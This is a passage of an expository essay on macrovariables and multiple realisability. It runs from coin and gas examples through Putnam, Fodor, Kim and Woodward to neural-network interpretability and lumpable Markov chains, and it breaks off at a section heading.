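# Macrovariables and multiple realisability, from physics and philosophy to neural networks

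## Macrovariables and their realisers

A macrovariable is a quantity that has the same value for many different detailed states of a system. Temperature is the standard example. The molecules of a gas at 20 °C can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and a thermometer shows the same reading for all of them. Multiple realisability means that different detailed states can correspond to the same high-level state. Physicists have used macrovariables since the nineteenth century to connect heat and pressure with the motion of molecules. Philosophers took up multiple realisability in the 1960s, when they argued about whether a mental state could be the same thing as a brain state. Artificial neural network researchers now meet both ideas when they try to use a few understandable quantities to describe a calculation that involves millions or billions of numbers.

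### Four coins

Four coins tossed in a row have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible outcomes, since each lands heads (H) or tails (T). An outcome such as HTTH is a microstate, a complete low-level description of the system at one moment. The number of heads is a macrovariable, a function that assigns one value to each microstate and gives many microstates the same value. *Thermal distributions 1* (Miller, 2025), a lecture for engineers, uses the number of heads to sort the 16 outcomes into five groups.

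| Number of heads | Microstates | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | HHHH | 1 |
| 3 | HHHT, HHTH, HTHH, THHH | 4 |
| 2 | HHTT, HTHT, HTTH, THHT, THTH, TTHH | 6 |
| 1 | HTTT, THTT, TTHT, TTTH | 4 |
| 0 | TTTT | 1 |

Each row is a cell, the set of all microstates for which the macrovariable has the same value. Coarse-graining replaces a microstate with its cell, so HTTH becomes "two heads". Each microstate in a cell is a realiser of that cell's value, so "two heads" has six realisers and "four heads" has one. The cell for k heads among N coins contains N!/(k!(N − k)!) microstates, which for two heads out of four is 24/(2 × 2) = 6.

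A macrovariable matters for how it groups microstates into cells, and the labels on the cells are a matter of convenience. Miller also records the excess of heads over tails, which runs 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 and gives the same five cells under other names. Shalizi and Moore write in *What Is a Macrostate?* that, for an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, an observer who measures pressure and volume ends up with the same cells as one who measures temperature and entropy.

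### From coins to a gas

A physics textbook from McGraw Hill makes the link to gases directly. In a gas of single atoms the microstate is the position and velocity of every atom, and pressure, volume, temperature and internal energy play the part that the number of heads plays for the coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) puts this in general form. Each molecule needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, so the microstate x of a gas with n molecules is a single point in a space of 6n dimensions. If M(x) is the high-level state that belongs to x, then the cell of a given state M is

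X_M = { x such that M(x) = M }.

The cells do not overlap and together cover the whole space, so they form a partition. Swapping the positions and momenta of two molecules of the same gas changes x but not M(x).

Philosophers say that high-level properties (A) supervene on low-level ones (B) when, in the slogan of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". The pressure of a gas supervenes on the positions and momenta of its molecules, since it cannot change unless at least one of them does. Any macrovariable supervenes on the microstate because it is a function of the microstate.

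Equilibrium and entropy both turned out to depend on the sizes of the cells. In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann divided the possible states of a single molecule into a grid and described the whole gas in two ways. An arrangement specifies which molecule is in which box of the grid, while a distribution specifies only how many molecules each box holds. He then counted the arrangements that fit each distribution. Suppose seven molecules share seven equal units of energy. There are 1,716 arrangements but only 15 distributions. If one molecule has all the energy, there are 7 arrangements, one for each molecule that could have it. If every molecule has one unit, there is only one arrangement. The distribution with the most arrangements has three molecules with no energy, two with one unit, one with two and one with three, which gives 7!/(3! × 2!) = 420 arrangements. Boltzmann identified equilibrium, the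 settled condition of a gas left to itself, with the distribution that has the most arrangements. The arrangements that fit a distribution make up a cell, and the entropy that now bears his name is the logarithm of the cell's size, multiplied by a constant.

The cells become far more unequal as the number of parts grows. For 128 coins, the cell "64 heads" contains more than 2 × 10³⁷ microstates, while the cell "128 heads" still contains one. Miller shows that the spread around an even split, relative to the number of coins N, shrinks as 1/√N, so after 10²⁰ tosses the share of heads would be one half to within roughly one part in 10¹⁰. This is why a gas can have steady macroscopic properties while its molecules move chaotically. Getting from counts to probabilities requires the further postulate that a system in equilibrium is equally likely to be in any of the microstates physically open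 to it. The largest cell also does not always contain most of the microstates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2008 work by Lavis on systems in which the non-equilibrium cells together are larger than the equilibrium cell.

Boltzmann's method assumes that molecules do not interact, and it works only if the grid lines run parallel to the position and momentum axes. Physicists and philosophers have proposed several justifications for using such a grid at all, but according to the encyclopedia, none is entirely satisfactory.

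### Why multiple realisability is cheap

It needs one because multiple realisability alone is no defence. Suppose someone calls the outcomes HHHH, THTT and TTHH "red" and the other thirteen "blue". Red then has three realisers and blue has thirteen, so both are multiply realisable, but we have learned nothing about coins. There are 10,480,142,147 ways to sort sixteen outcomes into cells, and all but the one that gives every outcome its own cell have at least one cell with two or more members, and so at least one multiply realisable value.

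Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) openly accept this consequence in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a study of how one might assess AI systems for consciousness. They treat multiple realisability as part of what it means to describe a system at a coarser grain, not as a further claim. They distinguish this modest sense from the much stronger thesis of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, that one mental state can occur in very different physical materials. Here the term has the modest sense. Any many-to-one function produces multiple realisability in this sense, so that property cannot be what makes temperature a better variable than red.

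*Why does generalization work?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes an imaginary universe whose workings look like a random mess, with nothing comparable to the gas laws or to cells and molecules. One could still sort the microstates of that universe into buckets in as many ways as one liked, but the buckets would be of no use.

Whether a grouping deserves to be a variable depends on the effect in question and the range of circumstances. In an example from Miller's lecture, electrons take the place of the coins. Each is a tiny magnet that points up or down in a magnetic field, and they are assumed to hardly affect one another. An up electron contributes a fixed amount of negative energy and a down electron contributes the same amount of positive energy, so the total energy depends only on the excess of one over the other. With three up and one down, it makes no difference to the energy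 which of the four is down. "Number up" therefore satisfies conditional irrelevance, which means that once the macrovariable's value is fixed, further low-level differences make no difference to the effect. The red-blue grouping does not, because it puts HHHH and TTHH together although their energies differ. If the field were stronger at one end of the row, "number up" would not satisfy it either, because the energy would also depend on which electron was down.

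Conditional irrelevance is not quite enough to make a macrovariable useful. Shalizi and Moore point out that one could lump every microstate into a single cell and predict, with perfect accuracy, that the system will be in that cell tomorrow. At the other extreme, a description that keeps every microstate separate summarises nothing. Useful macrovariables lie somewhere between. *Certifying Learned Variables* (2026) characterises them as variables that preserve the structure relevant at their scale while suppressing microscopic detail, and gives temperature, pressure and magnetisation as examples.

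A system can have more than one correct set of cells. Thermodynamics describes a gas by bulk quantities for the whole container, while hydrodynamics uses densities that vary from place to place, so its cells are much smaller. Shalizi and Moore observe that experiments support both theories for many systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly argues against searching for a single true decomposition of a neural network, on the grounds that biology and neuroscience rarely have a single correct level of analysis either. This seems right, but it doesn't justify the red-blue grouping, because a system can have several good sets of cells and still have billions of bad ones.

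### Neural networks in brief

An artificial neural network is a calculation built from many simple units, called neurons by a loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next, until the last layer produces the output, such as a label for an image or a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, while the activations change with every new input. For a trained network, the microstate on a given input is the list of all its activations.

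Researchers want to know what those activations represent. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives edges in an image and the concept "Golden Gate Bridge" as examples. Because a network has a limited number of neurons, one neuron often encodes several features, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as a major obstacle.

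For that reason, researchers often look for a feature in a direction rather than in a neuron. In a layer with just two neurons, the activations are a point on a plane. The value of a feature in the direction (1, 1) is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. The patterns (3, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all give 4, and they lie on a straight line, which is one cell. In a layer of a thousand neurons, the cell would be a flat region of 999 dimensions. Every direction in a network, including one picked at random, defines a multiply realisable macrovariable in this way, whether or not the network uses it.

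### Causal models and interventions

Whether a network uses something is a causal question, and a causal model can state it precisely. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from its direct causes. An intervention overrides one variable's rule to set it to a chosen value, and everything downstream follows from the new value. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the points in a network's calculation that store intermediate results as variables, and modifications to the calculation as interventions.

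Suppose a machine takes two whole numbers and outputs "yes" if their sum is even and "no" otherwise. One design adds the numbers, stores the total, and checks whether it is even. Another checks whether each number is odd or even, without adding them, and outputs "yes" if both are odd or both are even. The two designs give the same answer for every pair of numbers, so you can't tell which design a machine uses from its inputs and outputs alone.

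Interventions can distinguish the two machines. If we overwrite the adding machine's stored total of 6 with 7, its answer changes to "no". The matching machine has no stored total to overwrite. An observer could still calculate the total from its inputs, and that total would predict the answer perfectly. But if we overwrite the note for the first number so that it reads "odd" although the number is 2, the machine answers "no", while the calculated total is still 6 and still predicts "yes". For this machine the total is a proxy, a variable that predicts well on observed cases but fails under a change that should have made no difference to it.

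The same procedure works on a neural network. A researcher stops the calculation at some layer, overwrites some activations, and lets the remaining layers run. But the high-level hypothesis may have a single variable where the network has thousands of activations, so the researcher needs an account of when interventions at the two levels match, which is the subject of causal abstraction.

### Four many-to-one relations in a network

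People who say that something in a neural network is multiply realisable may mean any of four relations, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Many different inputs can produce the same internal value. A neuron that adds its two inputs has an activation of 5 for the inputs 1 and 4, and also for 2 and 3. The weights are the same in both cases, and the realisers of the activation are the pairs of inputs.

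Many activation patterns can carry the same feature value, as (3, 1) and (2, 2) did above. This is a separate relation, even though inputs produce activation patterns, because there are usually patterns that no input produces. Suppose the weights and constant for a layer's second neuron are always double those for its first. Real inputs then produce patterns such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), but never (3, 1). A researcher can still create (3, 1) by setting the activations by hand, but the later layers' response to it may have no bearing on anything the network does by itself.

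Many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of ten neurons with different weights has 3,628,800 such orderings. If a neuron uses the common ReLU rule, which turns negative totals into zero, doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. The realisers here are whole networks, and the differences between them are rather uninteresting, because a reordered network performs the same steps with its neurons in different positions.

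Algorithms with different steps can produce the same behaviour. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe such a system: what it computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. In an example from He and colleagues, a cash register computes sums, may use decimal or binary notation, and may be made of gears or silicon.

Chandaria and colleagues treat Marr's levels as successive coarse-grainings. They note that the full details of the implementation determine the algorithm, and the algorithm determines the behaviour, but not the other way round. Two networks that give the same answers may share an algorithm with different weights, like the reordered layers, or may have as little in common as the adding machine and the matching machine. A table that lists the right answer for each of the 10,000 ordered pairs of whole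 numbers from 0 to 99 has even less in common with either machine. It behaves exactly like both on those pairs, but it stores no totals, records nothing about odd and even, and has no answer when given the number 100.

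## Philosophical arguments about multiple realisability

Philosophers who argue about multiple realisability usually mean the strong thesis of Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor that creatures with very different bodies can be in the same mental state. Putnam and Fodor drew conclusions from it about what mental states are and whether psychology could ever become a branch of physics. Their critics replied that if the bodies really differ, what we learn from one creature may not hold for another. This reply also applies outside the philosophy of mind, to anyone who studies a few realisers of a high-level state and then makes a claim about all of them.

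### Pain in mammals and octopuses

In the 1950s and 1960s several philosophers held that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, much as the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Putnam attacked this view, the identity theory, in a 1967 paper later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). A person can know that she is in pain without knowing anything about her brain, but Putnam did not think this refuted the theory, since she can also know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules. He considered it an empirical question whether pain is a brain state, and he asked what would have to be true for the answer to be yes.

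Putnam argued that if identity theorists are right about pain, there must be a physical-chemical state that a creature's brain is in when, and only when, the creature is in pain. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs must all be capable of this state, since Putnam took it as certain that octopuses feel pain, and no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain could be in it. It must also be a law of nature that any extraterrestrial creature in pain is in this state. Putnam conceded that evolution might have arrived at the same state many times, since octopuses and mammals evolved what he regarded as virtually identical eyes from different kinds of cell. But identity theorists made their claim about every mental state, so they would be refuted by a single mental state, such as hunger, that octopuses and mammals share but that has a different physical basis in each. Putnam found it overwhelmingly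 probable that there is such a state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets the argument out in three steps:

1. At least some mental kinds are multiply realisable by distinct physical kinds.
2. If a mental kind is multiply realisable by distinct physical kinds, it cannot be identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

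The argument is valid, and step 2 is hard to deny. If hunger were identical to the octopus's state, no mammal could be hungry. An identity theorist could call "the octopus's state or the mammal's state" a single physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc. The argument therefore depends on step 1, which Putnam supports with a judgement of what is likely.

Putnam's own hypothesis, a version of functionalism, was that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. A table describes the organism by giving the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. A creature can feel pain if it has the right kind of table, whatever its states consist of. Putnam preferred this hypothesis because we recognise hunger or thirst by behaviour, and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar physical details.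 Similar behaviour is still rather weak evidence of similar organisation, as the adding machine, the matching machine and the table of answers showed. Putnam also remarked that everything has such a table under some description, and he later developed this point into an objection to functionalism.

### Money and the laws of economics

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from psychology to every science other than basic physics. He started from what philosophers of the time took reduction to require. Let S₁ → S₂ be a law of economics, which means roughly that situations of type S₁ bring about situations of type S₂. To reduce it to physics we need

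S₁ ↔ P₁, S₂ ↔ P₂ and P₁ → P₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are physical kinds and P₁ → P₂ is a law of physics. The two-way statements are bridge laws, and they have to be laws of nature in their own right.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. When two coins have the same face value but one contains more precious metal, people hoard that one and spend the other. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signing a cheque. Fodor accepted that each exchange is a physical event. But a physical description that fitted every actual and possible exchange would be a very long list joined by "or".

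According to this argument, economics reduces to physics only if a bridge law connects each economic kind with a physical kind. The only physical description that fits all monetary exchanges is a list of alternatives, and such a list is not a physical kind. So economics does not reduce to physics, even though every event it deals with is physical.

Fodor supported the claim about lists, on which much depends, with an example. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and another that friction causes heat. It is also true that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat, but this hardly seems to be a law. Fodor admitted that his argument was circular, because he explained kinds as whatever appears in laws and laws as whatever connects kinds, and he did not know how to avoid the circularity.

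Fodor proposed that, instead of bridge laws, separate physical laws lead from the different realisers of S₁ to realisers of S₂. In terms of cells, microstates in the cell S₁ end up in the cell S₂, possibly by different routes. Laws in economics and psychology can therefore have exceptions even if the laws of physics have none, because an unusual microstate in S₁ can end up outside S₂. Economists could remove the exceptions by splitting S₁ until each physical form of money counted as a separate kind, but then they would have no general law of money.

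Fodor's picture explains how one law could hold for very different realisers, but it gives us little reason to expect that one will. If shell beads, banknotes and cheques all obey Gresham's law through separate physical mechanisms, their agreement looks like a coincidence, and we have no obvious reason to expect a fourth kind of money to obey it too.

### Kim's jade

Jaegwon Kim turned this difficulty into a dilemma in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. Suppose a collector examines a thousand pieces of jade, finds that all are green, and then discovers that all were jadeite. "All jade is green" still has a thousand positive instances and no exceptions, but they give her no reason to expect nephrite to be green. The generalisation combines two laws,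 "jadeite is green" and "nephrite is green", and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Philosophers call a kind projectible if observing something in some of its members gives us reason to expect it in the rest. On Kim's account, jadeite and nephrite are projectible, but jade is not.

Now suppose that pain has the realiser A in humans, B in reptiles and C in Martians. Kim assumed that sciences sort things into kinds by their causal powers, and that a particular instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it on that occasion. There are then two possibilities:

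- A, B and C have the same causal powers. In that case they belong to one kind, and pain has no variety of realisers that could stop us identifying it with that kind.
- A, B and C have different causal powers. In that case pain is like jade. Studies of human pain tell us nothing about pain in reptiles, and there can be no general science of pain.

Fodor was especially vulnerable to this argument because he had insisted that "A or B or C" was too mixed a list to appear in a law. A creature is in pain exactly when it is in A or B or C, so if the list is too mixed to appear in a law, it is hard to see why pain should be any different.

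Kim concluded that psychologists should expect local reductions, one for each type of physical structure. David Lewis had made a similar suggestion in 1969. Pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs without contradiction, just as the winning lottery number could be 61 last week and 03 this week. Ruth Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, states that if psychology's predicates name multiply realised functional properties, then the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots are necessarily different sciences. Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that a mental state might have several neural realisers even in one person's brain at one moment, which would leave local reductions with almost nothing to generalise about.

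Some real kinds behave like jade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colin Klein argued in 2008 that few if any of the discoveries materials scientists have made about brittle steel carry over to brittle glass. Temperature does not behave this way. In a gas it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, in a solid it involves vibrations within a lattice, and even a vacuum with no molecules in it can have a temperature. Yet heat flows from the hotter body to the colder one whatever they are made of, so this generalisation carries over from gases to iron.

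Kim could reply that gases and iron must then have the same causal powers. But these are the same only with respect to heat exchange. Gases and iron carry sound differently and respond very differently to being struck. In his dilemma, Kim treats sameness of causal powers as all or nothing, but generalisation requires only that the realisers be alike with respect to the effect in question.

### Do the realisers really differ?

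William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that philosophers make brains look more varied than they are by comparing them too finely. These philosophers count a human and an octopus as being in the same mental state because they behave in loosely similar ways, but count their brains as different because of small anatomical details. Bechtel and Mundale claimed that mental types and brain types match across species when both are compared at the same level of detail. They pointed out that neuroscientists study animal vision to understand human vision, which would be odd if the brains worked in unrelated ways.

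Whether an octopus's eye counts as the same as a mammal's depends on how finely we describe them. Putnam cited the two as virtually identical, but Mark Couch (2004) observed that octopus and primate eyes have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they respond to different stimuli. The level of description also matters for memory. John Bickle (2003) argued that one chain of molecular reactions turns short-term memories into long-term ones in flies, sea slugs and mice, so their anatomically different brains share a realiser at the molecular level. Ken Aizawa replied that the proteins in that chain differ between species. Neither seems to be wrong about the biology. Whether two brains have the same realiser depends on how we group their states, as does whether they have the same mental state.

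Lawrence Shapiro (2000) doubted that any grain of description would give defenders of multiple realisability what they want. He did not count a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one as different realisations of a corkscrew, because they do not differ in any way that matters for removing corks. Devices that do the same job in different ways do count as different realisations, but he argued that they then have little in common beyond "numbingly dull" laws, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

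Aizawa later drew attention to cases that escape this objection, in which differences between the realisers compensate for one another. The neuron that outputs 5 for the inputs 1 and 4 as well as for 2 and 3 is a simple example. The differences between the inputs matter, since changing only the 1 to a 2 would change the output. Yet later layers do exactly the same things with the 5 in both cases, and what they do may be far from dull. This answers the objection well when the realisers are states of a single system, but it is less clear that it helps with humans and octopuses.

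In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Shapiro and Thomas Polger counted two systems as a case of multiple realisation only if they perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways, and the differences contribute to what the systems have in common. They also denied that the same behaviour is enough to show the same psychological function. Camera eyes and compound eyes met their conditions, but the brains of surgically rewired ferrets did not. Researchers had rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see, but they were worse than normal ferrets at telling some visual patterns apart, so Polger and Shapiro concluded that the function was not the same. They accepted that multiple realisation sometimes occurs, but denied that it is common enough to favour functionalism over a modest identity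 theory. Ronald Endicott objected that they offered few, if any, explicit examples of mental states that are identical to brain states.

Elliott Sober's 1999 argument grants multiple realisability but denies that it refutes reductionism. Putnam had held that a high-level explanation is better than a low-level one because it is more general. Sober replied that scientists want depth as well as breadth. A low-level explanation gives more detail about fewer cases, and he saw no objective rule for preferring breadth to depth or the reverse. He also noted that anyone who believes in multiple realisability already assumes that a system's low-level physical properties determine its high-level ones. In his view, this commits them to the causal completeness of physics, the thesis that physical effects have only physical causes. If we explain an event by citing its causes, physics has a kind of completeness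 that no other science has, which Sober called "reductionism of a sort".

The temperature of a gas has many realisers and is still a textbook example of successful reduction, so multiple realisability does not rule out reduction. But knowing whether a property reduces does not tell us whether what we learned from some of its realisers will hold for the others, which is the more important question for jade.

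### The pigeon and the scarlet card

Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) describes a pigeon trained to peck at red things and at nothing else. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet card. Did it peck because the card was scarlet or because the card was red? Kim's reasoning about realisers would suggest that scarlet was the sole cause, since the card could not be red without being some particular shade.

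Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including everything the effect required and nothing more. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. The card's being scarlet is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card. Its being coloured is not specific enough, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue one. The card's being red is proportional to the pecking.

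The proportional cause depends on the bird as well as the card, so studying the card alone cannot identify it. A second pigeon trained to peck only at scarlet would peck at the same card in the same way, but for that pigeon "scarlet" would be the proportional cause.

Proportionality does not exclude every strange grouping, however. Suppose the first pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles it. Then "red card or tickle" is arguably proportional to the pecking, since the bird pecks if either is present and does not peck if both are absent. But this grouping is again a list joined by "or". Learning something else about how red cards affect the pigeon, such as how quickly it pecks after seeing one, would give us no reason to expect the same of tickling.

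### Conditional irrelevance

James Woodward gives a related idea a more exact form, as a condition on interventions. Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, states it for high-level variables U, low-level variables L and an effect E. L is irrelevant to E conditional on U if

1. changes in U make a difference to E;
2. changes in L make a difference to E; and
3. once U has a particular value, further interventions on L that are consistent with that value make no difference to E.

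For the pigeon, U is whether the card is red, L is its exact shade, and E is whether the bird pecks. Replacing a scarlet card with a blue one changes U and L, and the bird stops pecking. If we replace the scarlet card with a crimson one instead, only L changes, and the bird still pecks.

The condition requires U to make a difference to E, so U cannot put all microstates in a single cell. It also requires L to make a difference to E, which excludes cases that are too easy. For example, Newton's theory of gravity ignores the colours of the planets, but no lower-level theory suggested that colour mattered to gravity, so Woodward thinks the irrelevance of colour needs no explanation.

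The condition answers Kim's question. What we learned about E from some realisers holds for the rest if the differences among them make no difference to E once U is fixed. Jade fails the condition when E is the weight of a carving of a given size, because jadeite is denser than nephrite. If the carver replaces jadeite with nephrite, the carving is still jade but weighs less. The collector's thousand green stones could not have revealed this failure, because L hardly varied among them.

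Since the condition mentions a particular effect, a high-level theory can satisfy it for some effects and not for others. Woodward calls a theory autonomous to the extent that it can account for its phenomena without information from another theory, and he stresses that this is a matter of degree. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids with very different molecules, but they do not determine each fluid's viscosity, which has to come from elsewhere. The classical statistical theory of dilute gases explains a good deal, but it gives wrong answers for specific heats (the heat needed to warm a given amount of gas by one degree), which require quantum mechanics.

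Woodward uses this to defend the ferret example. It would be silly to deny that water and oil obey the same equations just because oil is thicker. Likewise, the rewired ferrets do worse than normal ones on some visual tasks, but this does not cancel their equal performance on others. He also accuses Polger and Shapiro of a "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy, because they count both the rewired ferrets' different vision and the rewired cortex's resemblance to a visual cortex against multiple realisation.

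He is also dissatisfied with multiple realisability as Fodor understood it. Suppose the generalisations of everyday psychology held for human brains only when their wiring and chemistry were exactly right, and for silicon-based Martian brains only under some equally delicate condition. Everyday psychology would then have two wildly different realisers, but it would break down at the slightest disturbance, and we would need to know the neurobiology of both species to predict when. A high-level theory is useful if it still holds after the small changes that happen all the time, such as the death of a neuron, and this has little to do with how much its realisers differ.

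### Why different realisers behave alike

Conditional irrelevance would justify a generalisation, but nobody can intervene on every realiser, so we still need some reason to believe that the condition holds for realisers we have not examined. Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics whose book *A Middle Way* is the subject of Woodward's comments, asks how systems that differ on a small scale can show the same pattern of behaviour on a large one. He thinks physicists can often explain this. For instance, they can explain why fluids and magnets behave alike near their critical points, which makes them members of one universality class.

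The jade collector lacked an explanation of this kind. Someone who knows why the energy of the four electrons depends only on how many point up can measure one of the six arrangements with two up and two down and be confident about the other five. She also knows that one measurement would not be enough if the field were uneven.

Woodward thinks that Fodor left such agreement as a massive coincidence. That is not quite fair to the 1974 paper, in which Fodor allows that neurology, or some more basic science, might explain why different neural events have the same effects on behaviour. But when Fodor later defended himself against Kim, he asked, "So then, why is there anything except physics?", a question that Loewer (2009) took as his title. Kim's challenge stands in any case where that question has no answer. If the known realisers agree by coincidence, we have no reason to expect the next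 one to agree.

Kim might say that any explanation will point to something physical that the realisers share, and that they therefore belong to one physical kind. He may be right, but Woodward does not mind, because he thinks a theory can be both reducible and autonomous. Woodward also considers talk of identity unhelpful, since a high-level quantity keeps only the small part of the low-level information that matters to the effect. Someone who wants to know whether a finding will generalise does not need to settle this dispute.

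### Deep networks as test cases

For most of this debate, the non-biological realisers were imaginary. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) argue that deep neural networks, which have many layers, are now the most plausible man-made realisations of sophisticated cognitive functions. Part of their evidence is that researchers have reconstructed syntactic trees, which are diagrams of how the words in a sentence group together, from the internal states of language models. These structures also seem to play a causal role in the models' grammatical behaviour.

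If a network and a brain share a capacity, it is much harder to argue that the capacity has the same realiser in both. Bechtel and Mundale could say that a macaque and a human have the same visual areas. To say that a network has them too, they would have to define a brain area purely by what it does. A brain area defined that way could be made of silicon, and would be the sort of abstract, multiply realisable thing that Putnam had in mind.

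But it is far from certain that deep networks share functions with human brains. A network that writes grammatical sentences might do so very differently from us, and Polger and Shapiro would not accept its behaviour as proof of a shared function. McGrath and Russin concede that a conclusive case for any particular network will take more work. For now, deep networks are test cases for multiple realisability rather than confirmations of it. They are still much better test cases than hypothetical Martians, because researchers can examine their internal workings and intervene on them.

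McGrath and Russin's argument about method is stronger. They distinguish the claim that mental kinds are not identical to physical kinds from the claim that psychologists can and must study the mind without studying its implementation. Many philosophers thought that multiple realisability supported both. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could at best implement the symbol-processing programs that psychologists already believed in, and were therefore of no interest to psychology. Bechtel and Mundale reversed the inference, arguing that since neuroscience has taught psychologists a great deal, mental states are not multiply realised.

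Both arguments assume that if the physical material is inessential to the mind, studying it is inessential to studying the mind. McGrath and Russin use chess to show that this does not follow. People can play chess with wooden pieces, coconuts or images on a screen, and a player who knows the rules can ignore what the pieces look like. But an observer who has to work out the rules by watching can learn from their appearance. If the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, that is a good clue that they all move in the same way. Coconuts might not provide this clue, but it is still evidence when it is available. Psychologists are like the observer because they also have to work out the rules without being told them.

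This refutes the inference, but it shows only that looking at the implementation can help, not that it is necessary. McGrath and Russin suggest that the success of deep learning may support the stronger claim. They cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that AI researchers have made more progress by scaling up systems that search for their own solutions than by building in human theories of thought. They rightly call this speculative. A theory that doesn't help anyone build a working system may still be the best explanation of how one works.

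Philosophical argument can establish what we should require of a macrovariable. It should make a difference to a stated effect, low-level differences should make no further difference once its value is fixed, and there should be some reason why this also holds for realisers that nobody has tested. Argument alone cannot establish that a particular brain or network contains such a variable, and Putnam and Fodor both presented their conclusions as empirical. Woodward has a good general argument that brains must have some stable high-level organisation, since creatures whose behaviour depended on the state of every neuron would not survive, but this argument does not identify any of the variables. Identifying them takes experiments. For example, if two pigeons both peck at a scarlet card, one may have learned to peck at red things and the other only at scarlet things, and showing them a crimson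 card would help tell which is which.

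## Mathematical conditions for a coarse description to predict itself

Woodward's condition of conditional irrelevance applies to any effect, such as a pigeon's peck or the weight of a carving. An important special case is when the effect is the macrovariable's own later value. If low-level differences don't affect that later value once we know the present one, we can forecast the macrovariable from its present value alone. Mathematicians have worked out exactly when this is possible for systems whose microstates and probabilities we know in full.

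### Lumpability

A Markov chain is a system that moves from state to state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the state it is in now. Here is one with three states:

| From | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose we group b and c into one cell, B, and leave a alone in another, A. The chain moves to A with probability 0.4 from both b and c, so when it is in B, we know its chance of leaving without knowing which of the two states it is in. The coarse description is therefore itself a Markov chain with two states, which leaves A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4. The two realisers of B behave differently, since the chain can go from c to b but never from b to c. This difference affects only its movements inside B.

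John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called such chains lumpable in a 1960 textbook. The condition is that for any two microstates x and y in the same cell, and for every cell C,

P(next state is in C | x) = P(next state is in C | y).

The equation describes a single step, but the chain is in some cell after every step, so the equation applies again each time and covers the whole future.

Suppose instead that c's probabilities are 0.1, 0 and 0.9. The chain then leaves B with probability 0.4 from b and 0.1 from c, so its future depends on the realiser. If we know only that the chain is in B, the probability that it leaves depends on how long it has been there. A chain that has just arrived from a is in b with probability 0.6 and in c with probability 0.4, so it leaves with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. This probability falls to 0.25 if the chain stays for one more step and to 0.22 if it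 stays for two, because the longer it stays in B, the more likely it is to be in c, which it rarely leaves. The probability of going from B to A is therefore not constant, and the coarse description is no longer a Markov chain.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) connects strong and weak lumpability with later ideas about prediction. A chain is strongly lumpable if the coarse description is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities wherever the chain starts. It is weakly lumpable if the coarse description is a Markov chain for at least one way of choosing the starting state. Most groupings of most chains are not even weakly lumpable.

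The weak form can be deceptive. In an example that Rosas and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a chain has four states. From 1 or 3 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. States 1 and 2 form cell A, states 3 and 4 form cell B, and the chain starts in a random state. To someone who sees only the cells, the sequence looks like tosses of a fair coin, and no amount of history improves the forecast. But someone who knows the microstate can predict the next cell with certainty, because 1 and 3 always lead to A while 2 and 4 always lead to B. The coarse description is a Markov chain, yet it omits all the information that determines the next cell. If an experimenter sets the state to 1, the next cell is always A, although the coarse description gives A a probability of one half.

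### Causal states

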